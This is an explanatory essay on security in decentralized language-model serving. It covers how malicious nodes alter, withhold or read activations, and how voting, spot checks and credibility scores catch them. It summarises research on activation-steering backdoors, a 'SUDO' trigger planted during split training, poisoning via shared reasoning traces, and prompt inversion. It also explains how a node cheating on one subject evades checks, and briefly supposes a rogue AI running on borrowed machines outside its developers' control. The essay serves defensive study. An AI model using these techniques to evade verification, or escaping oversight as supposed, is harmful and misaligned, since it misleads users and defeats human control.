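# Untrusted machines in decentralized model serving: corrupted results, verification and deliberate sabotage

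## How a model is served by machines that nobody vouches for

A large language model is a program that continues text. A user sends it a prompt, and it produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. This work is called inference, or serving, to distinguish it from training. Most people use such models through a company that owns the machines and is responsible for the results. Decentralized serving replaces the company with people, mostly strangers to one another, who lend their graphics processors (GPUs) over the internet, and software that joins these into one service. A *node* is one machine together with its one operator.

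The main reason to split a model across machines is memory. A processor needs fast access to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, has 176 billion of them, which take up 352 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Petals* that BLOOM needs 44 nodes if each has a GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory, or 22 if the parameters are compressed to 8 bits. A single GPU can also run the model by fetching it piece by piece from ordinary memory, but then each token takes at least 5.5 seconds. Since a model is a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one below, the obvious places to split it are between layers.

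### One request, step by step

Petals, the system that Borzunov and colleagues built, was an early public network of this kind. Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallax*, who built a competitor, call it a pioneering effort. The user runs a small program, the client, which holds only the tables that translate between tokens and numbers, less than 3% of BLOOM's parameters. The nodes hold everything else. Each node has a *stage*, meaning a run of consecutive layers, and the client begins by looking for a *chain*, a sequence of nodes that together hold all the stages. Then it goes like this:

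1. The client cuts the prompt into tokens and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each.
2. It sends the vectors to the first node, which runs its layers on them. The result is another array of numbers, an *activation*.
3. The second node takes this activation as its input, applies its own layers and passes the result on, and so on down the chain.
4. From the last activation the client computes a probability for every possible next token, and picks one.
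5. It looks up the vector of that token and sends it down the same chain. The loop repeats until the answer is complete.

For a model as wide as GPT-3, the activation for one token is 12,288 numbers, or 24 kibibytes, and a recipient can't tell by looking at them whether they are correct. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of Petals in which a node sends its activation to both the next node and the client, which can then compare checksums. This catches a node that sends them different arrays, but not one that sends both the same wrong array, because the checksums match.

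In *prefill*, the whole prompt passes through the chain at once, and the first new token comes out. *Decoding* follows, with one trip through the chain per token. In the attention step, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. When a new token arrives, the layer compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens and mixes in their values accordingly. The keys and values of past tokens never change, so each node stores those of its own layers (the KV cache), and only the newest token has to travel through the chain during decoding.

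Errors persist in this store. Suppose the third of five nodes returns a wrong activation during prefill and works perfectly from then on. The fourth and fifth nodes have already computed keys and values from the bad numbers and stored them. Those entries will be used to compute every later token, even though the operators of the nodes storing them did nothing wrong.

Experiments with random faults are consistent with this. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in three open models during thirteen kinds of task, with one fault per trial. The answers were more vulnerable to faults in prefill or in the computation of the first token than to later ones. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) injected faults directly into the stored keys and values of an 8-billion-parameter model. For 13 of the 16 bit positions in a number,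 the output stayed coherent but differed from the correct one, so a reader would not have noticed the error without a clean run for comparison. Serving software often reuses the stored entries when several prompts begin the same way, in which case one bad block affects every request that reads it. Both studies concern accidental hardware faults, so they give an idea of where damage spreads but probably understate what someone who chooses the error could do.

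### Public networks, then and now

Volunteers kept Petals running as a public service. In a 2023 test, Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on 14 machines from private homes and university labs in Europe and North America, at 0.83 tokens per second. Machines could join without anyone's approval. A new node reads a directory that the participants maintain jointly and chooses to load the layers where the network is slowest. It then measures its own speed and announces it. Clients choose a chain of nodes based on these self-reported speeds and the network delays they measure themselves.

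A current example is Block's Mesh LLM, in which one command downloads a model and joins a public network. McKelvey's *Mesh LLM* (2026) describes three ways the system can handle a request: run it on the user's own GPU, forward it to a node that has the whole model loaded, or split it across nodes, so that one holds the first sixteen layers, a second holds the next sixteen, and other nodes hold the rest. Splitting is a last resort, so a node with enough memory always runs the full model, and nodes with a network delay above 80 milliseconds are excluded from splits. Each node is identified by a public key and connections are authenticated, so the recipient of an activation can identify the key it came from, but authentication does not verify that the activation's values are correct.

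The models have also grown. In June 2025, Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) let anyone with a GPU join without permission and hold a stage of DeepSeek-R1, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The last node in its chain picks the next token, whereas in Petals the client does. A year later, *Shard*, by the developer leyten, reported a 744-billion-parameter model split over six GPUs, with a seventh as coordinator, across six US states. It ran at about 30 tokens per second, up from fewer than two with the plain version of the loop. Most of the gain came from using a small model to guess several tokens ahead, so that one trip through the chain can confirm a handful of them, and from keeping many such trips under way at once. Shard does not yet let anyone join, but this is on its roadmap. *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Li, Jiang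 and Xu, 2026) proposes a common framework for inference across independently operated machines. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document without the status of a standard.

Distance between machines slows both serving a model and checking its results. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, timed a model split across three identical GPUs in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Moving activations between the sites took 58 milliseconds per decoding step, 1.4 times as long as the computing. The same transfer took 10 milliseconds inside a data center. A check that sends large arrays to a third party therefore adds more time, relative to the work it checks, than one that mainly needs some extra arithmetic.

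Splitting a model across nodes exposes the user to different risks than keeping a whole copy on each node. Nair and Saini (2026), in *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network*, study the whole-copy kind. Their nodes forward a request to whichever node probably still has the keys and values for the beginning of that prompt. If the information about who stores what is out of date, the user loses only time, since every node can compute the full answer. This holds as long as nodes do nothing worse than stop working, which Nair and Saini state as an assumption. Without that assumption, the node that serves a request controls the whole answer, though it is also clearly the one to blame if the answer is wrong. It could run a cheaper model, or no model at all, and return whatever text its operator likes.

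In a split model, a bad node controls only its own stage, but the honest nodes after it carry its error forward. Noticing that the result is wrong (*detection*) therefore doesn't by itself identify the node that made it wrong (*attribution*). Some systems complicate this further. In Parallax, Tong and colleagues spread several copies of the model over many nodes and build a chain for each request from stages of different copies, depending on which nodes are fast at that moment. Two requests sent a second apart by the same user may then pass through different nodes.

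### Broken, lazy and malicious nodes

Wrong numbers can come from a node for quite different reasons. A *broken* node has bad memory or the wrong version of the model, and its operator may not know. A *lazy* node saves work: its operator wants the payment or the credit for serving a large model and runs something cheaper. A *malicious* node is there to make the result wrong, and its operator may well spend more on this than honest work would cost. (The motives belong to the operators, of course. The machine just computes.)

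The distinction matters because a defense that works against one kind of bad node can fail against another. A fine larger than the savings from cutting corners should deter a lazy operator, but it does nothing about a faulty memory chip and may do little to deter someone whose reward comes from outside the network. Lazy and malicious operators also have reason to hide their errors from a checker, which a broken node does not do.

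Computer scientists drew similar distinctions long before anyone split a language model across machines. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) sorts the participants of a shared service into Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Altruistic participants follow the rules, rational ones deviate when it benefits them, and the Byzantine class includes the broken, the misconfigured and the malicious, which is too broad for the present purpose. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic security models, describes a finer division into obedient, faulty, strategic and adversarial nodes, which is close to honest, broken, lazy and malicious. Malicious operators can also act out of self-interest. *Building Regular Registers with Rational Malicious Servers and Anonymous Clients* (2017) concerns storage servers that gain from preventing a correct result, whereas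 the rational nodes of the older model gain from saving effort. Such an operator has something to lose by being caught, so penalties may deter it.

A node with a *Byzantine fault* keeps taking part in the system, unlike a crashed node, which stops and is noticed by the others. *A Survey of Fault-Tolerance and Fault-Recovery Techniques in Parallel Systems* says that such a node's behavior "can be arbitrary and inconsistent", that it may collude with other failed nodes, and that the correct nodes have no automatic way to tell that anything has failed.

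Petals handles crashes well. The client keeps a copy of every input it has sent to each stage. When a node disappears, the client removes it from its list, finds another node with the same layers and sends it the saved inputs. The replacement uses them to rebuild the lost keys and values. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a smaller version of BLOOM, with one transmission in a hundred failing. On sequences of 128 tokens, the system processed 3.4 tokens per second, compared with 0.18 for the usual method of starting over.

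None of this machinery reacts to a wrong activation that has the right size and arrives on time. It can even preserve the error, because the client saves the bad activation as the input to the next stage. If the node that holds that stage later crashes, its replacement will rebuild its store from the bad activation.

### Why two honest nodes disagree

With ordinary software on mixed hardware, two machines that run the same computation correctly will usually produce different numbers. This makes it hard to check a result in the natural way, by repeating the computation on a second machine and seeing whether the numbers match.

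The cause is rounding. Models commonly compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only seven bits for the fraction. Just above 1, the numbers that BF16 can represent lie about 0.0078 apart, and anything in between goes to the nearest one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with the three numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0:

- Add the two small ones first and you get 0.0043. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which is more than halfway to the next representable number, so the result is 1.0078.
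- Start with 0.0016 and 1.0 instead. Their sum, 1.0016, rounds to 1.0. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which again rounds to 1.0.

The machine followed the rules of the format both times, so neither result is a mistake. Only the order changed. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result for these three numbers, but the order still changes the result for some other numbers.

A layer of a language model consists mostly of very long sums. A GPU splits each sum into pieces, computes them in parallel and adds the partial results. The split affects rounding, and it depends on the model of GPU and the shape of the arrays, because the manufacturer's software picks the method estimated to be fastest. The GPU's special circuits for multiplying matrices also round in undocumented ways that differ between hardware generations. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across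 GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications on three types of Nvidia GPU, using identical inputs, 32-bit arithmetic and the standard software. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output numbers differed, by at most five millionths of the output's scale. Rounding in BF16 is about ten thousand times coarser than that.

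Even a single machine can give different answers to the same prompt. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which concluded that varying load, which changes the batch size, is the primary reason answers vary in nearly all such services.

Most of these differences don't change the text the user sees, but they can when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question and parameters, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on. When a small reasoning model was set to always pick the likeliest token, its score on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about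 nine percentage points across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size.

Such differences can sometimes be avoided. Cooper and colleagues also wrote replacement routines that fix the order of every sum in advance, and with these the multiplications matched to the last bit on all three GPUs. The routines are slower because they forgo the special matrix circuits and the automatic search for the fastest settings on each machine. They also leave out attention and some smaller steps, and the tests covered only Nvidia hardware with the same software on every machine. Public networks can have more varied hardware. Mesh LLM runs on Apple, AMD and Nvidia processors and on machines with no GPU. Making all of them add in the same order would be much harder, and volunteers would have to accept the slowdown.

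For now, anyone who compares two results has to allow a *tolerance*, a numerical difference that is accepted because honest machines also differ by that much. If the tolerance is too tight, honest operators get blamed for differences caused by their graphics cards, while a loose one lets a wrong result pass as rounding error. Even an error that small can change the text when two tokens are nearly tied.

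Who can tell a wrong answer from a rounding difference, and how much work that takes, depends partly on who wants the answer to be wrong and how badly. A lazy operator saves a little electricity, while an attacker may want to mislead one particular user. A less familiar possibility is that defenders want wrong answers. If a *rogue agent*, an AI system that keeps itself running outside the control of its developers or any lawful operator, were to run on borrowed machines like these, the people trying to stop it might want to operate malicious nodes themselves.

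## What a malicious node can do: alter, withhold and read

For each request, a node in a chain receives an activation, runs its layers on it and sends the result onward. A malicious operator can *alter* the result by sending numbers other than those the node's layers would produce from its input. The operator can also *withhold* the result by sending it late or not at all, or *read* the incoming activation to work out what the user wrote or something about the user.

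The words "from the input it received" matter for deciding who is to blame. An honest node that gets a bad activation will pass on a bad result, but it has altered nothing. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, comparing what a node sends with what its stage would compute from the activation it received. Honest rounding differences don't count as altering, but a deliberate change does, even if it is no bigger than a rounding difference.

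The user often can't tell these abuses apart. Shi and colleagues showed that one node can make a model end its answer almost as soon as it begins, through small, carefully chosen changes to the model's activations. This looks like withholding to the user, but the node has altered its results. A checker can look for the wrong activations by *replaying* the node's work (running it again on a trusted machine and comparing the results), but if a node withholds its result, there is nothing to compare.

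### Altering

The crudest way to alter an activation is to add noise, flip the signs of its numbers or make them all up. The operator needs no knowledge of the model or the prompt, and the node can sit anywhere in the chain. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tried noise and flipped signs on a language model in training, and the model failed to converge even after many training steps. They also explain why the next node is no help. In other kinds of distributed training, several machines compute comparable results, so an outlier stands out. A stage in a chain has one predecessor and nothing to compare its input with. Their example is a node that sends only zeros. (A simple filter could reject that particular array, but Lu and colleagues expect real tampering to be much less obvious.)

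When a model serves requests, the user may be the one who notices corruption, because enough noise turns the answer into gibberish. Very small noise has little effect. When Shi and colleagues added random changes about as large as the differences between honest GPUs, three recent models did their tasks about as well as before. Noise between these extremes can produce answers that read well but are wrong, as in the bit-flip experiments on stored keys and values. Someone who corrupts numbers at random can't choose what these answers will say, so this kind of attack can make a service useless but is poorly suited to misleading a particular person.

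Lazy operators alter results to save work. *VeriLLM* (2025), a proposal for checking decentralized inference, lists the shortcuts to expect from them: running a smaller or compressed model, stopping early, and passing off old or invented activations as newly computed. A node that holds one stage of the model has fewer shortcuts available than a node with a whole copy, because the next node's layers work only with the kind of activation they were trained on, and a stage from a smaller model usually produces vectors of the wrong length. The single-stage node can still compress its parameters or skip a few layers.

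Compression is acceptable when everyone knows about it, as can be the case in Petals. It becomes substitution when the operator has promised the uncompressed model. A single answer from a slightly worse model looks much like one from the right model. The loss shows up, if at all, in the average quality of many answers, which a single user rarely measures.

Substitution is also a concern in ordinary paid services that involve no chain. Many customers reach a model through a routing service, which forwards each request to one of several providers. Anthropic points out in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) that a user can't check whether such a service has secretly substituted another model to save money, and that judging by the output alone is unreliable. Some sellers also offer unofficial access to well-known models through "shadow APIs". *A Compute Center Anyone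 Can Join* (2026), a design for peer-to-peer inference, cites a study of them called *Real Money, Fake Models*. It is hard to say how common substitution is, because most affected customers have no way of knowing about it.

A cheaper model makes answers worse in no particular direction. To push an answer toward chosen content, an operator has to change the activations so that the later layers produce that content. Researchers also use this technique, called *activation steering*, for good purposes, changing a model's activations while it runs to make it more truthful, for example. In *Backdoor Activation Attack*, Wang (2023) used the technique to attack the safety training of language models.

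*ActivationBackdoor*, which Su, Zhang and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in 2026, applied it to models split between participants. A backdoor is a behavior that stays hidden until a trigger condition is met. Shi and colleagues describe the attack as conditional steering at inference time. They point out that the method doesn't try to keep its changes small, and that its detection tests used a tool that looks for statistically unusual activations, not one that checks whether a node computed its stage correctly. A large change may well fail such a check. *ActivationBackdoor* is therefore better evidence that altered activations can direct an answer than that a node can do this without a careful checker detecting it. *Integrity of peer-to-peer distributed LLM inference under malicious nodes*, which Cihangiroglu and Nocera published in July 2026, is about defense. Shi and colleagues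 count it among the methods that compare activations with reference values, and among earlier attempts to identify the node at fault.

Steering the output takes more knowledge than adding noise. The operator has to predict how the remaining layers will respond to a change, which in practice requires the whole model's parameters and knowledge of how the network has split it. These networks mostly serve open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The operator doesn't need the text of the prompt. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who sees only the activations that arrive.

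In systems like SYNTHETIC-2, the last node has an advantage because it also picks the next token. It can write whatever answer its operator wants without having to steer the model. Users will notice that a fluent answer is false only if they already know the facts.

### A bad answer and a bad model

The damage from altering an answer mostly ends with the request. Honest nodes don't change their parameters while serving a model, so once the malicious node is gone and the others have discarded the keys and values they computed from its output, the next answer is unaffected. Training changes the parameters, and any corruption that gets into them remains after the node leaves.

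*Backdoor in the Middle*, a paper from the decentralized training company Gensyn, describes such a case. Gensyn split a model with one billion parameters into four stages and made the node with the second stage malicious during post-training, the later part of a model's training. Much like a node in the middle of a serving chain, it saw neither the prompts nor the generated text and could change only its own stage. The finished model behaved normally unless a prompt contained the word "SUDO", in which case it gave unsafe answers 94% of the time. Its performance on its intended task did not suffer, so the usual measurements during training did not reveal the backdoor. After a further round of safety training, the trigger still worked about 60% of the time.

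That result was for a small model with one trigger word. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, 2026) reports similar results for three widely used models that already had safety training. A single participant in distributed training planted triggers that worked 80% of the time, and only 7% of the attacks were detected. Work on defenses has begun. *SENTINEL* (2026), for example, places trusted verifier nodes between the stages of a model in training.

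Serving and training overlap because models also learn from answers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a form of reinforcement learning in which nodes exchange only text. Each node uses its own copy of a model to write answers to problems, a fixed rule scores them, and every node trains on the pooled results. In most of the experiments, one node in four was malicious. In one of these, the malicious node solved school math problems correctly but put the sentence "All hail to the thief" into its reasoning. The rule scored only the format and the final answer, and this kind of training rewards an answer as a whole, so the honest nodes' models learned the sentence along with the math.

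The attacks got the malicious content into 60% of the honest models' answers in as few as 20 rounds of training, and in the worst cases into all of them within 50 rounds. As defenses, Blagoev and colleagues propose checking how probable an answer is under the model that supposedly wrote it, or having another language model judge it. These defenses stop nearly every attack except, according to the 2026 version of *Hail to the Thief*, one that makes the models write needlessly long answers.

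This matters for serving because some networks exist to produce training data. Prime Intellect used SYNTHETIC-2 to collect four million reasoning traces, a kind of text used to train later models. If nobody filters out a wrong answer from such a network, it can affect the models trained on it.

### Withholding

A node needs no knowledge of the model to delay or drop requests, and its position in the chain hardly matters because every token has to pass through every stage. If the chain produces one token per trip and one node computes correctly but waits a second before sending each result, a 300-token answer takes five minutes longer.

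Users notice delays easily, but they can't easily tell malice from a slow home connection. Networks like these expect honest nodes to crash occasionally. In Nair and Saini's design, the other nodes learn of a crash only when a timeout expires, so they can't tell a crashed node from one that drops requests on purpose. A node that is only slow may never trigger the timeout.

The client in Petals replaces a node that stops responding, whether or not the failure is deliberate. If many nodes hold the same stage, an operator who runs only one of them can therefore cause a pause but can't stop the service. The problem is worse if one operator runs most of the nodes for a stage. It is also worse if clients keep returning to a slow node because it announces a high speed, which can happen in Petals because nodes report their own speeds.

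An operator can also refuse selected requests. To refuse one user, a node only has to recognize that user's connection, which is possible wherever nodes exchange data with the client directly, as they do in Petals. Refusing requests on one subject is harder, because the node first has to find out what each request is about. A refused client will normally get its answer from another node, so selective refusal works as censorship only if nearly all the nodes serving the same stage of the model take part.

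### Reading

Checking a node's results can't detect a node that only reads the data it receives, because its results are correct. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) assume a participant that runs its layers faithfully and sends on the correct activation, but keeps a copy of what it received and later tries to reconstruct the prompt from it.

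How hard it is to reconstruct the user's input depends on the node's position. The first node in a Petals chain receives one vector per token, which the client has looked up in a public table, so the node can use the same table to recover the tokens. Qu and colleagues exclude this case by making the user's own machine the first participant. Further along the chain, the layers have mixed information from different tokens. Many different inputs then produce nearly the same activation, and earlier reconstruction methods tend to get stuck on these inputs, most of which are meaningless as text. This difficulty doesn't prove that activations from deep inside a model are safe to give to a stranger.

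The experiments contradict this. Qu and colleagues split Llama-65B, an open model with 65 billion parameters, evenly among four participants and placed the attacker last, after three quarters of the layers. On a collection of traveler reviews from Skytrax, the attack correctly recovered 88.4% of the prompts' tokens. The best earlier method, which they adapted for comparison, recovered 22.8%.

The attacker in this experiment knew all the model's parameters, as anyone can with an open model. Keeping some of them private helped little. Users sometimes customize an open model with small sets of extra parameters, called adapters. When each participant knew only the adapters for its own layers, the attack still recovered 85.4% of tokens from one customized model. Adding random noise to the activations reduced recovery only to 79.5%. Qu and colleagues found that the standard defenses either badly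 damage the generated text or require too much computation. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) proposes one based on information theory.

Luo, Yu and Xiao published a separate attack on prompts in split models in the same year. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) extends the threat to models that accept images, with one attack that tries to recover the image's pixels and another that tries to recover its meaning.

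A node may be able to learn sensitive facts about a person without recovering the text of the prompt. In *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that activations alone can expose sensitive personal attributes. The collections they tested included ECHR, which Qu and colleagues had also used. Qu and colleagues doubted that guessing single attributes, such as gender or location, was much of a threat in practice, because a long prompt often mentions several different values of the same attribute.

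A common idea for protecting prompts is to run part of the model on the user's own hardware. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) divides a model between the user's GPU and an untrusted one in the cloud, so that only activations travel over the network. Going by the recovery rates above, though, sending activations instead of words is not much protection by itself against an operator who wants to read the prompt.

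Reading leaves the results intact, so it has to be detected by watching for use of the information. In 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers, and someone used them. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that the routing service OpenRouter disconnected three providers. A fake secret that turns up elsewhere is evidence of a leak, but it doesn't show whether the provider misused the prompt or an intruder took it. In a chain of nodes run by strangers, the result would be even harder to interpret, because every node received the prompt in some form.

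### A node that is honest except on one subject

Suppose a node computes everything correctly except for requests about one particular medicine, and steers the answers to those. It has to read activations to find these requests and alter its results to change the answers. It has the chance to read activations for the whole prompt during prefill, before the model generates any of the answer. It only needs to identify the prompt's subject, which is presumably easier than recovering the text.

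The definition of altering covers this case because it applies to each request separately. The case also shows that a node's good record is weak evidence about its next answer. If one request in a thousand concerns the medicine, and a checker sends the node 200 test prompts with the same mix of subjects, there is an 82% chance that none of the prompts concerns the medicine, in which case the node gets a perfect score.

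Borzunov and colleagues warned in 2023 that test requests should be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, since a malicious node could otherwise behave well for the testers and send wrong results to everyone else. *VeriLLM* takes into account operators who watch message timing to guess whether a request is a check. The node in this example passes the tests without having to recognize them, because they are about something else.

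Replaying a random sample of real requests is better, because the sample doesn't depend on the checker's guess about which subjects matter. If a checker replays 1% of all requests, each corrupted answer has a 1% chance of being replayed. After 100,000 requests, the node has corrupted about 100 answers, and there is a 37% chance that the checker has replayed none of them. An operator who wants to mislead one person, once, has a 99% chance of avoiding detection. Replaying every request would catch any change larger than the tolerance, but it would at least double the work.

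## Repeating the work on several machines

The simplest way to check a result is to compute it again on another machine and compare. This is called *redundant computation*, and it takes two forms. In *voting*, several nodes do the same job, and the requester accepts the result that most of them return. In a *spot check*, the checker gives a node a job without telling the node's operator that it is a test. The checker either knows the answer already or works it out afterwards.

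Much of the theory comes from volunteer computing, in which the public lends home computers to science. SETI@home began in May 1999 to search radio telescope recordings for extraterrestrial signals, and had about a million active participants at its peak. According to *SETI@home* (2025), its developers' own account, wrong results came from overheated or overclocked hardware, from bugs, and in some cases from volunteers who hacked the program to get credit for jobs they hadn't done. Those nodes were broken or lazy, whereas *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems* (Sarmenta, 2002) deals with malicious ones. Designers of inference networks still cite it, most recently in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*.

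### Voting, spot checks and credibility

The formulas are in *Volunteer Computing* (Sarmenta, 2001), the doctoral thesis that preceded that paper. Sarmenta assumes that a trusted server hands out a large batch of independent jobs and that a fraction *f* of the computers belong to saboteurs. Each saboteur returns a bad result with probability *s*, independently of the others. Sarmenta also makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that any two bad results for the same job match, so saboteurs can outvote an honest computer.

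With voting, the server keeps handing out copies of a job until *m* results match. Let φ be the probability that any single result is bad (*f* times *s*). The server accepts a bad result if bad results would form the majority among 2*m* − 1 copies, which has the probability

Σ C(2m−1, j) · φ^j · (1−φ)^(2m−1−j), summed from j = m to j = 2m−1,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. For *m* = 2 this is 3φ²(1−φ) + φ³. If 5% of results are bad, voting reduces the errors to 0.7%, at an average cost of 2.1 copies per job. Raising *m* reduces errors exponentially, so voting is very effective when bad results are rare. It does badly when they are common: at φ = 20%, waiting for six matching results still leaves more than 1% errors. There is also no cheap version, since even a slight improvement means doing everything at least twice.

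Spot checks cost less. Suppose a fraction *q* of the jobs a computer gets are tests. When it fails one, the server bans it and throws out everything it has returned in the current batch. A saboteur who cheats constantly gets caught early, while one who cheats rarely does little damage. The best strategy is to plan on about 1/*q* bad results per batch, and Sarmenta shows that even then the error rate stays below

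f / ((1−f) · q · n · e),

where *n* is the number of jobs per computer in the batch and e is 2.718. With 5% saboteurs, 10% tests and 50 jobs per computer, that is 0.4%. So spot checks beat voting's 0.7% here, for 11% extra work instead of more than double.

This result depends on throwing out old answers, so chat users would not get it. A scientific project can wait until the end of the batch before it uses any results, but a chat user has already read the answer, and perhaps acted on it, by the time the node fails a test. If one job in ten is a test, a malicious node gets an average of nine corrupted answers through to users before it corrupts a test, regardless of how often it cheats.

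The bound also depends on keeping banned saboteurs out. If they can return under new names and stay for only *l* jobs each time, the bound becomes *f*/(*q*·*l*). If 10% of jobs are tests and each identity lasts ten jobs, this equals *f*, which is no better than not checking. Sarmenta pointed out in 2001 that a new free email account takes minutes to set up.

Sarmenta's solution combines the two methods. The server estimates the probability that each result is correct, called its *credibility*, and has the job repeated until this passes a threshold. If bans can't be enforced, a computer that has passed *k* spot checks has a credibility of 1 − *f*/*k*. In one of the thesis's examples, at most 20% of computers are bad and the threshold is 99.9%. A new computer starts at 80%, six passed checks raise this to 96.7%, and after 200 checks the server accepts the computer's results without having the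 job repeated. Agreement between computers also raises a result's credibility. When two computers with credibilities of 96.7% and 99.8% agree and a third, at 93.3%, contradicts them, their shared answer has a credibility of 99.92%, so the server accepts it.

Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* simulated 200 computers, 20% of them saboteurs. To reduce errors to one in a million, plain voting would need more than 32 times the original work. A credibility-based method with spot checks and bans needed about three times the original work. A variant that treats each vote as a spot check of the voters needed little more than 2.5 times, even without bans.

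These are averages for saboteurs who cheat at a constant rate, so they don't cover an operator who behaves well until the node has high credibility and then starts cheating. Sarmenta suggests giving later results less credibility as one possible guard, but a node that corrupts only its answers about one medicine would still look highly reliable.

### What volunteer projects learned in practice

SETI@home moved in 2005 to BOINC, a general platform for such projects. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes the platform's standard method of running each job on two unrelated computers. If their results disagree, the job runs on a third, and so on until enough results match. This halved SETI@home's effective computing power. The developers then gradually exempted computers that had returned several verified results in a row, apart from random checks. A computer lost its exemption after a single failure.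 The exemptions reduced the overhead to a few percent.

BOINC also needed a rule for when results agree, since its computers round differently. SETI@home accepted two results if their frequencies were within 0.1 hertz and values such as signal power were within 1%. Fixed tolerances like these work when small differences stay small. In many physical simulations the differences grow, so BOINC can group computers by processor type and operating system and send all copies of a job to one group. Language models' answers can diverge in the same way. Matching the hardware would help here too, but it would leave fewer nodes to choose from for each stage.

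Anderson points out that some jobs, such as testing whether a large number is prime, nearly always have the same answer, so a cheater can return that answer without computing anything and will mostly get credit. The remedy is to require extra output that depends on intermediate steps. This also applies to model serving, because next tokens are often just as predictable. A much smaller model will frequently pick the same token, so a checker learns more by comparing activations than by comparing tokens.

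### Two proposals for Petals

In 2023, Borzunov and colleagues suggested both forms of repetition as possible extensions to Petals. For the spot checks, a few nodes called *validators* would regularly visit all the others. Validators would give nodes reward points for serving the model. They could also send test requests, ban nodes that return wrong outputs and perhaps take back their rewards. Borzunov and colleagues accept that users would still get some wrong outputs, but expect the checks to expose bad nodes eventually.

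The tests have to look like ordinary requests, which is harder to arrange for a stage in the middle of a model than for a home computer analyzing radio signals. The node normally receives activations computed from real prompts, so random numbers would be recognizable as a test. To make a convincing test, the validator has to run a plausible prompt through all the earlier layers, and then through the tested layers to get the right answer. It should also keep the session going for as long as a real conversation, which takes more computing. Replaying real users' requests would make the tests plausible, but it would also let the validator see what people asked.

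*HadAgent* (2026), a design for serving AI agents, has "master" nodes recompute every result. The masters also periodically re-check a random sample of recent tasks by voting among themselves. The sample comes from standard benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. Operators can't predict which tasks the masters will pick, but the benchmarks are public, so a malicious operator could presumably recognize their questions and cheat on everything else. Recomputing ordinary results gives stronger protection, but it accounts for most of the added computation.

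The other suggestion for Petals is a form of voting. The client sends the same data through several *disjoint chains*, which have no node in common, and compares the outputs. With two chains it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which output is right, so it needs a third to take a majority.

### Whole chains or single stages

Suppose 5% of nodes are bad and the model has eight stages. A chain is clean only if all eight of its nodes are good, which has a probability of 0.95^8, or 66%. In general, with a bad fraction *f* and *K* stages, the probability of a clean chain is (1−*f*)^*K*.

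With two disjoint chains, both are clean 44% of the time. In another 45% of cases, exactly one is clean, and the client sees a conflict. In the remaining 11%, both are bad, and the client sees two identical wrong answers if the bad nodes coordinate.

With three chains, at least two have to be clean. If *p* is the chance that one chain is clean, the probability of this is 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or 74%. That is a small improvement for three times the computation. One bad node spoils the work of the seven good nodes in its chain, and two bad nodes in different chains defeat the vote even if they hold different stages.

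The same 24 nodes do much better if they vote at each stage. Three nodes run stage one on the same input, the majority result goes to the three nodes holding stage two, and so on. Bad nodes can now do harm only if at least two are at the same stage. The chance of a good majority at one stage is 99.3%, and at all eight it is 94%.

The difference grows with the length of the chain. These are the chances of a clean result when 5% of nodes are bad:

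| Stages | One chain | Majority of three whole chains | Three nodes voting at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 74% | 94% |
| 14 | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| 22 | 32% | 25% | 85% |

From 14 stages on, a single chain is more likely to give a corrupted result than a clean one, and voting among whole chains makes a corrupted result even more likely. BLOOM on 22 small GPUs would be well past that point. In chains this long, more copies help only if they vote at each stage. Voting at each stage also works better in shorter chains. With eight stages, five nodes at each stage raise the chance of a clean result to 99%, while five whole chains raise it to 79%.

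Voting by stage adds overhead that the arithmetic doesn't include. For every token, someone has to collect and compare three activations at each of the eight stages before the next stage can safely begin. Each group of three can go no faster than its second-fastest member, because it needs two matching results to continue. All 24 nodes also have to store keys and values for the conversation. However, the three nodes at a stage start from the same input, so rounding differences from earlier stages don't accumulate between them as they do between whole chains.

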